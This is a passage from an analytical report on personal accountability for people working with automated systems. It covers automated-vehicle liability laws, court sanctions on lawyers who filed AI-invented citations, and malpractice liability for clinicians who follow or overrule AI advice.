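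Hirvonen applies these ideas to automated decisions in government. Finland's constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, and people whose rights they violate can ask for their punishment. A draft law on automated decisions extended this principle to the people behind the software. It required authorities to record who had developed a system, who had approved the documents and who was responsible for testing. Parliament adopted a slightly less detailed version, which took effect in May 2023.

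Hirvonen worries that staff will not talk openly about mistakes and near misses if they could face criminal charges. But she does not want to abolish personal responsibility. Clear duties can protect civil servants from unfair blame, and she sees no real conflict between personal responsibility and just culture as long as only serious misconduct is a crime. The Finnish approach also has an advantage over blaming whoever signed the decision, because a person who approved or tested the software had some control over it. She expects most failures to have so many contributors that courts may struggle to hold any of them responsible.

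Hirvonen thinks it is too early to copy aviation's safety rules directly. One difficulty is that a near miss between two aircraft is a distinct event that a controller can report, while an automated system can slightly harm thousands of people. She criticises the draft of the EU AI Act for requiring reports only of serious incidents and certain legal breaches involving high-risk systems. Under such a rule, a slightly unfair benefits calculation might never count as an incident, however many people it affected. She also complains that the draft did little to let other organisations learn from the reports.

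### Moving liability off the person in the seat

Some countries have changed who is liable when software is driving a car. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it meets a safety test. The company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to regulators for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that occur while the system is driving. That person must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

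If the vehicle needs the user to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and gives them a set period to respond. The immunity ends when that period does, even if the user has not taken over. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to mislead regulators about safety, and restricts marketing that could lead drivers to think a car drives itself when it does not. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of its effects.

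The Act would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position. The immunity applies only to authorised vehicles, and a company uses a safety driver because its test car is not yet ready to drive without one. Drivers who use ordinary driver-assistance features also remain fully liable.

France adopted a similar rule earlier, which took effect in September 2022. A driver who uses an automated system according to its conditions is not criminally liable for what the car does while the system controls it. If someone is killed or injured during that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of an offence, but prosecutors must prove it was at fault. As in the UK, the driver's protection ends if they ignore a request to take over. The main difference is that the UK also gives a licensed company continuing duties to the regulator, while France relies more on ordinary criminal negligence.

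In 2021, a law reform committee in Singapore published proposals that cover AI in general and include no special immunity for drivers. It discussed offences for people who carelessly create or use harmful software, or who fail to act once they know of the harm. Another option was to give organisations duties like those in workplace safety law. This approach could apply to a bank or a hospital, but it would leave individuals less certain about what they have to answer for.

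Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compare the French and Singaporean approaches with the British proposals that came before the Act. They find that the three models differ over who should carry most of the criminal liability, but that each is meant to draw a clear line between liability and immunity. They also criticise lawmakers for treating the producer of an AI system as a single entity, when several companies may have supplied its parts and data. They recommend training and licences for users, and tests of whether people can regain control after a transition demand.

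Such tests would address the gap that Elish found in autopilot certification. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over, and tests show that one user in twenty needs longer. The law would then make those users liable for a failure that the company could have predicted. A regulator could require a longer warning, or require the car to stop safely on its own. Google's self-driving project instead decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem, and stopped relying on a human to take over.

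### Careless operators

Some operators are careless, and a rule that excused everyone who works with a machine would excuse them too. Watching a television show while supervising a test car is different from failing to understand a confusing set of alarms. Putting a phone away takes no special skill, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution could plausibly make more people do it. Avery is reluctant to hold manufacturers strictly liable for every accident after a handover, because some drivers are negligent.

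Few of the reforms described here would remove this deterrent entirely. The British and French rules apply only while the system is in control, and just culture still allows punishment for recklessness. A better criticism is that reformers may excuse too much. If "reckless" covers only the most extreme behaviour, a reviewer who routinely signs files without reading them might never face any consequence.

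One answer is to penalise careless conduct before it causes an accident. Uber already had cameras that filmed its drivers, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the company rarely checked the recordings. If managers had reviewed a sample every week, they could have warned drivers the first time they used a phone and dismissed them the second time. Drivers would have faced a modest penalty that was likely and prompt, instead of a remote risk of prison. Managers would also have learned how many drivers stopped watching the road after twenty uneventful minutes. If most of them did, Uber would have had good reason to put the second person back in the car.

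## Court sanctions on lawyers who file unchecked AI output

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist or misstate ones that do, and lawyers keep filing the results, even though personal responsibility should work well on them. They sign court papers by name, anyone can look up a cited case in a few minutes, and a judge can penalise them personally. If that doesn't make lawyers check AI output, personal responsibility will probably achieve less with a loan officer whose wrongful refusals nobody ever sees.

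### What the signature certifies

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading, motion or other paper they file for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the paper's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. States have similar rules. Under Tennessee's *Rule 11.02*, for example, the lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

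These sanctions are mostly a form of process accountability. A lawyer who cites a case without reading it has not complied, even if the argument turns out to be sound. Lawyers who have read the case can draw a weak but arguable conclusion from it and still comply. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

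A judge can fine the lawyer, order them to pay the other side's legal fees or, in extreme cases, decide the lawsuit against their client. A Rule 11 sanction must be limited to what will deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from doing the same. The law firm normally shares responsibility. According to a Supreme Court opinion on Justia, an earlier version of the rule applied only to the lawyer who signed. The current rule therefore gives firms more reason to supervise.

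A judge can also refer the lawyer to a disciplinary body, which holds its own proceedings and may suspend or disbar them. In November 2023 a Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had noticed his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to heavier penalties

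*Mata v. Avianca*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in June 2023, made the problem famous. A passenger had sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, which made up several decisions. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

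Schwartz searched for one of the cases and could not find it. He relied on it anyway because, he testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." He made a commission error by disregarding the result of a check that had worked.

The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions, according to Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. He found bad faith largely because, after the airline questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and misled the court. Above the Law reported that he did not refer them for discipline on his own initiative. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

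Some later penalties have been much heavier. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon issued orders in December 2025 and March 2026 totaling $110,204.38, the largest figure involving an American lawyer in Vaquill's analysis of the database. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and it called this a coverup.

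In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed false citations three times, including in his reply to an order asking him to explain the first batch. Fourteen of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Because the judge had raised the matter herself, she had to find bad faith, a standard that could let a merely careless lawyer escape sanctions. The default judgment also penalized the client, who had far less control over the citations than the lawyer.

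In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

Judges in these cases treat candour as a reason for leniency, much like the approach to honest mistakes in aviation. Part of the penalty is therefore for hiding the error, so a lawyer who plans to confess promptly if anyone notices has less to fear from skipping the check.

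### The English High Court

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court of Justice dealt with two cases of false citations together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim, and an earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI for her research. The High Court thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and given untruthful evidence about it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison.

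The court did not start contempt proceedings against the lawyer because she was very junior, and proceedings against her alone could not address possible failures by the people who had trained and supervised her. It referred her to her regulator, along with the question of whether her supervisors had met their obligations. It also referred the law centre's solicitor, but found that a paralegal who had followed his instructions was not to blame.

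In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application. The solicitor had not realised this, and contempt requires more than negligence, so the court referred him to his regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

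The judges said that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake citations, and that referral to a regulator would usually be appropriate. They noted that professional guidance had failed to prevent the problem. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must now take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers check AI research, and courts may ask whether they did. This partly answers Elish's concern about blame falling on the nearest person, because the people who control training and supervision may also have to explain what they did, although the judgment does not specify what will happen if they cannot.

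### What the database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that it contained 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. A week earlier, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves.

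| Year of decision | American entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, slightly more than twice the 2025 total. An entry is not necessarily a sanction. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of deterrence, since only the lawyers have a licence to lose. In October 2025, Cronkite News (2025) reported 128 American entries for lawyers and 189 for self-represented people. A year later, both figures had grown four- to fivefold, and lawyers still made up about 40 per cent of the combined total. If the heavier penalties had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have fallen. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster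 that year, and judges may be more likely to write about a lawyer's mistake.

### The missing denominator

The number of cases in the database is roughly

N × f × d

where N is the number of filings that people prepare with AI and f is the share of them that contain false material. The chance that a court notices the problem, and that its decision reaches the database, is d. Successful deterrence would reduce f, but the database shows only the product.

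Known American cases of lawyers filing unchecked AI output rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If lawyers' use of AI grew fivefold and detection improved threefold, the share of uses that led to such a filing stayed about the same. If use grew tenfold with the same improvement in detection, that share roughly halved, and sanctions might have been working well. If use only doubled, the share more than doubled.

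Detection has probably improved because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, but it is still patchy. According to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, judges in one appeal asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed that about half the cases in its opponent's brief were false or mislabelled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the main legal databases.

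The number of false filings could rise even if lawyers check as often as before, because the tools have also changed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. About 25 per cent were false in the earliest models, 1.23 per cent in the best model of mid-2024, and 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document.

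Liu and colleagues see the growing number of cases as a challenge to the idea that well-publicised sanctions would make lawyers more careful. The growth shows that sanctions have not solved the problem, but without knowing N and d, nobody can tell whether they have reduced it.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the known American hallucination cases by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, and gets about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this leaves out undetected errors and includes filings that did not involve AI. It would be more useful to divide by the number of lawyers' filings that used AI, and better still to check every citation in a random sample of those filings.

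*The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that 13.9 per cent of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in two categories of federal lawsuit show signs of AI drafting beyond what one would expect from older complaints. The estimate is based on writing style and excludes complaints on standard forms. There does not seem to be a comparable estimate for lawyers.

### Why a large penalty may not change routine checking

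Suppose a brief cites ten cases, and looking them up takes a lawyer an hour, worth $300. At GPT-5.1's error rate, and if errors occur independently, the brief has about a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation. Under the earlier checking rule, a lawyer who expects to pay $3,000 if caught will check the citations only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 20 per cent. For a lawyer who expects to pay $110,000, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent.

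Large penalties should therefore strongly affect lawyers who consider them. But the rule depends on the lawyer's own estimate of the error rate. Schwartz's estimate was zero, and a lawyer who expects no errors won't think checking is worthwhile, however large the penalty.

Most lawyers must know by now that ChatGPT can invent cases, but they may trust a product designed for their profession. Such products gave false information in response to 17 to 33 per cent of queries in a 2025 evaluation cited by the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. In an appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the judges warned that even tools from trusted legal companies carry this risk.

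Lawyers also tell judges that they had no time to check, as Liu and colleagues found in several cases. A deadline tomorrow can easily outweigh a penalty that might never come. Every unchecked brief that goes unchallenged also makes the next check easier to skip, as with the loan officer's unread files.

Even certain detection does not deter some people. In a series of decisions in a New York case, a federal court penalised a plaintiff and its lawyer and later found invented cases in most of the plaintiff's new motions. The response to the resulting request for sanctions contained more invented cases, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. The lawyer had let other people use his filing account to submit papers he had not written or reviewed, so the name on a document did not show who had prepared it. Such cases are extreme, and are weak evidence of how ordinary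 lawyers respond to the threat of a fine.

Supporters of sanctions can fairly reply that the database records only failures, so it misses lawyers who read about *Mata* and now look up every case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that penalties for submitting fabricated AI output to a court must be "severe and visible". Visibility may matter more than severity, because publicity can correct lawyers' estimates of both AI's error rate and the penalty.

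### What courts and firms have added

American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in court filings, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. California's State Bar and the Texas Supreme Court have proposed similar rules.

Verification rules mostly restate an existing duty, though they may remind a lawyer of it at the right moment. A similar reminder did not make people check significantly more in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment. Disclosure orders could do more, because judges would know which filings to examine and the disclosures would help researchers estimate N. But a lawyer who expects disclosure to attract scrutiny has a reason not to disclose.

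Firms can build checking into their routine work instead of leaving it to whoever signs the filing. After its case, Haringey Law Centre told staff to check every citation they received from a barrister. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, says that lawyers who manage firms must set clear policies on AI. In *Lnu*, the appeals court required the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years.

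Automated tools could reduce the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent with access to legal search tools on 1,300 excerpts, many containing errors they had planted. Using GPT-5, the agent found 84.4 per cent of the false citations. Judging by its overall score, only about two in five of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would spend some time on false alarms. It was reliable at spotting non-existent cases but found only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references.

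Checking whether a real case supports an argument is harder than checking whether the case exists. Demir gave ten AI models passages from court opinions and asked which of several summaries matched the case cited. When the correct summary was missing, the six conventional language models still chose a wrong one between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. Wrong choices from the best of these six fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second, specialised model agreed.

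Whenever a lawyer files a brief, a court could check whether the cited cases exist and send the result to the lawyer and the judge. This would make detection of invented cases almost certain, which higher fines cannot do. It would also show how many lawyers file false citations, including those who now go undetected. It would do less about real cases that lawyers cite for points they do not support, a problem in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database.

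## Malpractice liability for clinicians who use AI

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about a patient could be sued for following the system or for overruling it. Often nobody knows until later which of them was right, whereas a judge can find out in minutes whether a case that a lawyer cited exists. Researchers have evidence on how the risk of being sued changes doctors' behaviour, because economists have compared the care of American patients who cannot sue their doctors with the care of those who can.

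### What the patient has to prove

Suppose a radiologist reads the brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and reports no bleeding. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug. But there was a small bleed, which the drug makes worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

To win a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The duty is rarely in doubt once a doctor takes on a case. A breach means that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. American and German law both use this scheme, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). An American jury, however,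 weighs the testimony of each side's hired experts, while a German judge usually relies on an independent expert.

English law gives doctors some protection when their profession is divided. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did, and *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, stresses that a wrong decision is negligent only if it was unreasonable. A radiologist who misses a bleed has not breached their duty if competent radiologists could have missed it too.

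A claim can also fail on causation. The patient must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that the clinician's carelessness caused the harm. If a correct reading would have saved only 40 of every 100 such patients from brain damage, the claim will normally fail even if the radiologist was careless.

Malpractice insurance usually pays most of any damages. The radiologist therefore risks time, worry and reputation more than savings, and perhaps a licensing investigation.

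### Following the system or overruling it

Now suppose that an AI system also examines the scan. There are four possible cases when the patient does have a bleed:

| AI system | Radiologist | Result | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the bleed | Agrees | The doctors withhold the drug | Usually nobody |
| Flags the bleed | Disagrees | The patient is injured | The radiologist, and usually the hospital |
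| Misses the bleed | Agrees | The patient is injured | The radiologist, usually the hospital, and possibly the developer |
| Misses the bleed | Disagrees | The doctors withhold the drug | Usually nobody |

The system can also raise a false alarm. A radiologist who accepts it might order another scan or delay a drug that the patient needed. This can also harm the patient, who is less likely to discover it.

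Berz argues that doctors should not be liable merely for overruling a system that is more accurate on average. The system may outperform the average radiologist but not the one using it, and a good average can hide poor results for patients who were rare in its training data. In her view, doctors have a duty to follow a system only if it has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England. The system must also suit the patient, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. A doctor who overrules such a system should be able to give a better reason than general unease.

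According to Berz, following an endorsed system is also normally reasonable, unless the doctor uses it outside its intended purpose or disregards symptoms that contradict it. Her demand for an explanation may protect patients less than she hopes, because Green presents evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation would at least give a court something to examine.

Berz thinks courts could view a patient's evidence more favourably if the hospital failed to record what an AI system recommended and how the doctor responded. She discusses an English case in which the court did this for an injured worker because the employer had not carried out noise tests that the law required.

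### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Before there was evidence, some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because standard care is the safest choice in court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of American adults. After the exclusion of people who failed comprehension checks or were otherwise ineligible, 1,356 remained.

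Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a high rating suggests a low risk of liability.

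Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
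| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the first experiment, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore rated somewhat lower than one who followed the AI and gave the high dose. Participants were also more forgiving of doctors who accepted wrong advice than of doctors who rejected correct advice.

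The repeat experiment found the same pattern among Americans, but the AI's support improved ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the first experiment. When the AI recommended the high dose, accepting and rejecting its advice now received similar ratings. The German doctors were more lenient than either public sample and gave similar ratings to accepting the two doses.

These results weaken the prediction that liability will stop doctors from using AI, but they do not measure how often a doctor would lose a malpractice case. All but one of the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding the doctor's decision reasonable. They read a single story about one disease, whereas a real jury would hear experts argue about whether to trust the system. The German doctors all came from university hospitals, so they may differ from the experts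 whom courts appoint.

Radiologists have more reason to worry, because an AI alert leaves evidence that the software detected what they missed. A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, one about a brain bleed and the other about a chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

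Some of the same researchers ran a second experiment with 282 people, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. This time the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always dismissed it. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the alert, and the rest read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after. The figures here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

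| Experiment | What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| First | The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| First | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| First | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | 33% |
| First | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
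| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

Reading the scan twice removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The first reading may also help the patient, because it is the kind of independent judgement that Green and Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But the experiment measured jurors' opinions, not how many bleeds radiologists found. A radiologist worried about lawsuits could take a quick first look just to have it on record. Bernstein also told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice would take longer.

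### Why agreement is the safer choice

Taken at face value, the first experiment implies that an AI alert makes jurors about a third more likely to side against a radiologist who misses a bleed. Disagreeing with the AI is then legally riskier, though the radiologist may be just as confident that the scan is clear. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such biases encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone shares the cost.

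In an example that Berz uses to illustrate a common mistake about probability, 1,000 women without symptoms have a mammogram, and ten of them have breast cancer. A test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women will flag nine women with cancer and about 89 without it, so only about one alert in eleven is correct. A radiologist who can tell that some of the 89 are healthy would help them by overruling the system, but would get little credit for it and might be sued after a single mistake. The radiologist is in much the same position as the loan officer who is held responsible only for defaults.

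In a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found that 32 per cent worried about their legal position when they overruled it. Almost as many said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only 6 per cent admitted to examining scans less thoroughly when the AI found no bleed, though people are poor judges of how carefully they check. The survey does not prove that fear of lawsuits has changed what radiologists report.

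### Choosing whether to consult the system

A doctor may be able to avoid a disagreement by not asking for the AI's opinion. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a doctor who must choose between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. The right treatment gives the patient a benefit u, and the wrong one does harm h. A doctor who cares only about the patient prescribes the standard treatment if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. A doctor who also cares about money and lawsuits, and has no AI, prescribes it if that chance is at least

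(1 + θr / (u + h)) / (2 + θl / (u + h))

Here r is the extra revenue from the nonstandard treatment, l is the doctor's expected liability if that treatment harms the patient, and θ is the weight the doctor gives to these personal concerns. If u + h is 100, θl is 50 and there is no extra revenue, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A patient for whom the standard treatment has a 45 per cent chance of being right will then receive it, even though the other treatment is more likely to be right.

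The doctor might also have an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the doctor is 60 per cent sure of the standard treatment and the AI recommends the other one, the doctor's confidence should drop to about 27 per cent, which is a good reason to switch. If the doctor was 95 per cent sure, it should drop only to about 83 per cent, and the AI's advice should not change the decision. The system is therefore most useful when the doctor is unsure.

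Dai and Singh show that payment and liability can lead doctors to use AI in clear cases and avoid it in doubtful ones. In a clear case, the doctor can earn a fee for using the AI with little risk that it will disagree. In a doubtful case, the AI is more likely to contradict the doctor, and a patient's lawyer could use that recommendation as evidence, so the doctor may prefer not to consult it. Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) that doctors would overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment". A more accurate system can make some doctors even more reluctant to consult it, because ignoring its recommendation becomes riskier.

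Two legal regimes could govern doctors' use of AI. Under what is considered the prevailing regime, standard treatment protects the doctor whatever the AI recommended, and the AI's advice only makes a lawsuit over nonstandard treatment easier or harder. Under the other, the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care, so doctors are liable if they depart from it and protected if they follow it. Neither regime is better for all patients, since each reduces the misuse of AI in some cases and increases it in others.

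The mock jurors gave weight to both standard care and the AI's advice, so they seem to fall between the two regimes. If real jurors do the same, giving standard treatment will not fully protect a doctor who consulted the AI and then overruled it, which gives doctors another reason not to consult it. The model fits less well in radiology, where a hospital may run the AI on every scan before the radiologist opens it.

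### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

Measuring how malpractice liability affects ordinary care requires similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such patients in the US military's health system. Active-duty personnel treated at a military hospital cannot sue over negligence, but their family members at the same hospital can, and so can active-duty patients at civilian hospitals.

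Military and civilian hospitals may differ in ways other than immunity from lawsuits, so Frakes and Gruber used the family members to estimate those other differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating an active-duty patient costs $800 less at a military hospital than at a civilian one, while treating a family member costs $300 less. The $300 reflects general differences between the hospitals, so the remaining $500 is the effect of immunity. They also looked at what happened when military hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

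NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study by Frakes and Gruber that used data on nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Frakes and Gruber found by two methods that hospital patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care. The difference was largest in diagnosis, where these patients had 22 per cent less testing. The study found no evidence that they did worse on measures that included deaths and readmissions.

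This is probably the best evidence that professional exposure changes behaviour in real work, but it offers little support for the view that exposure improves safety. Doctors provided more care when patients could sue, without a measurable benefit. But Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and a small benefit would be hard to detect. Military patients are also healthier than average, and their doctors are more often salaried. Doctors whose patients cannot sue still face other forms of exposure, such as losing a promotion or a licence. Even when a family member sues over care at a military hospital, the defendant is the federal government, not the doctor.

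Liability may sometimes lead doctors to treat less. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* uses the same military rules and finds that immunity seemed to increase caesarean sections and the intensity of treatment during childbirth. Doctors who fear lawsuits presumably choose whatever is easiest to defend, which sometimes means doing less. With AI, the easiest choice to defend may increasingly be the one the system recommended.

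### nH Predict and the employer's target

Clinicians also answer to employers, who can watch their decisions much more closely than a court can. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group owns, manages the care of older Americans who need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. These patients are mostly insured through Medicare Advantage, private plans that provide the benefits of the public Medicare programme. NaviHealth's nH Predict software compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long that patient will need this care. Care coordinators follow each patient's progress, and a doctor employed as a medical director is supposed to make any decision to refuse further coverage.

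In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the software's estimates, then tightened it to 1 per cent. Employees who strayed from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal.

If a coordinator has 20 patients with estimated stays of 20 days each, a 1 per cent target allows four extra days across the group. If one patient needs another week, the group exceeds the target unless other patients leave early.

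Many coordinators are nurses or therapists with a licence and a professional duty to the patient. Suppose that supporting a longer stay raises a coordinator's chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points, and that the job is worth $60,000 to them. The expected cost is $1,200. If ending the stay too early carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing a licence worth $200,000, the expected cost is only $100. These figures are invented, but the employer's stronger influence is realistic, because the employer sees every case and can act within weeks. Self-interest alone would favour supporting the longer stay only if the chance of losing the licence were more than twelve times as high. Coordinators may still do the right thing when it is against their own interest.

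Patients' families filed a proposed class action the same month. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The families claim in their complaint that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90 per cent is not the software's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if so few patients appeal, coordinators and medical directors would seldom learn of a mistake or have to answer for one.

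UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, its division that includes naviHealth, said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. No court has yet decided who is right. The judge held that federal law overrode several of the families' claims but let them pursue claims for breach of the plans' written terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

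In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. They include performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These records may confirm or contradict STAT's account of the targets. The two sides were still gathering evidence in September, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts.

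Because the defendants are companies and the remaining claims concern contracts, the coordinators and medical directors will pay nothing if the families win. A human signature on each denial may have made little difference to the outcome if the person who signed it or prepared the file had to agree with the software to keep their job.

### Rules for hospitals, doctors and insurers

In the United States, who bears the duty depends on what the AI does. A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, addresses discrimination in "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simple scoring charts. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals, practices and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. An employed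 doctor does not bear these duties personally, but a doctor who runs a practice alone may.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy in April 2024 that makes doctors who choose to use AI responsible for responding properly to its recommendations. They should also be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. The policy is advice to the state boards, which decide for themselves whether to discipline anyone. Holding the individual doctor responsible makes most sense when the doctor chose the tool and had time to question it, and less sense when a hospital runs the AI on every scan, because the radiologist then has much less choice about using it.

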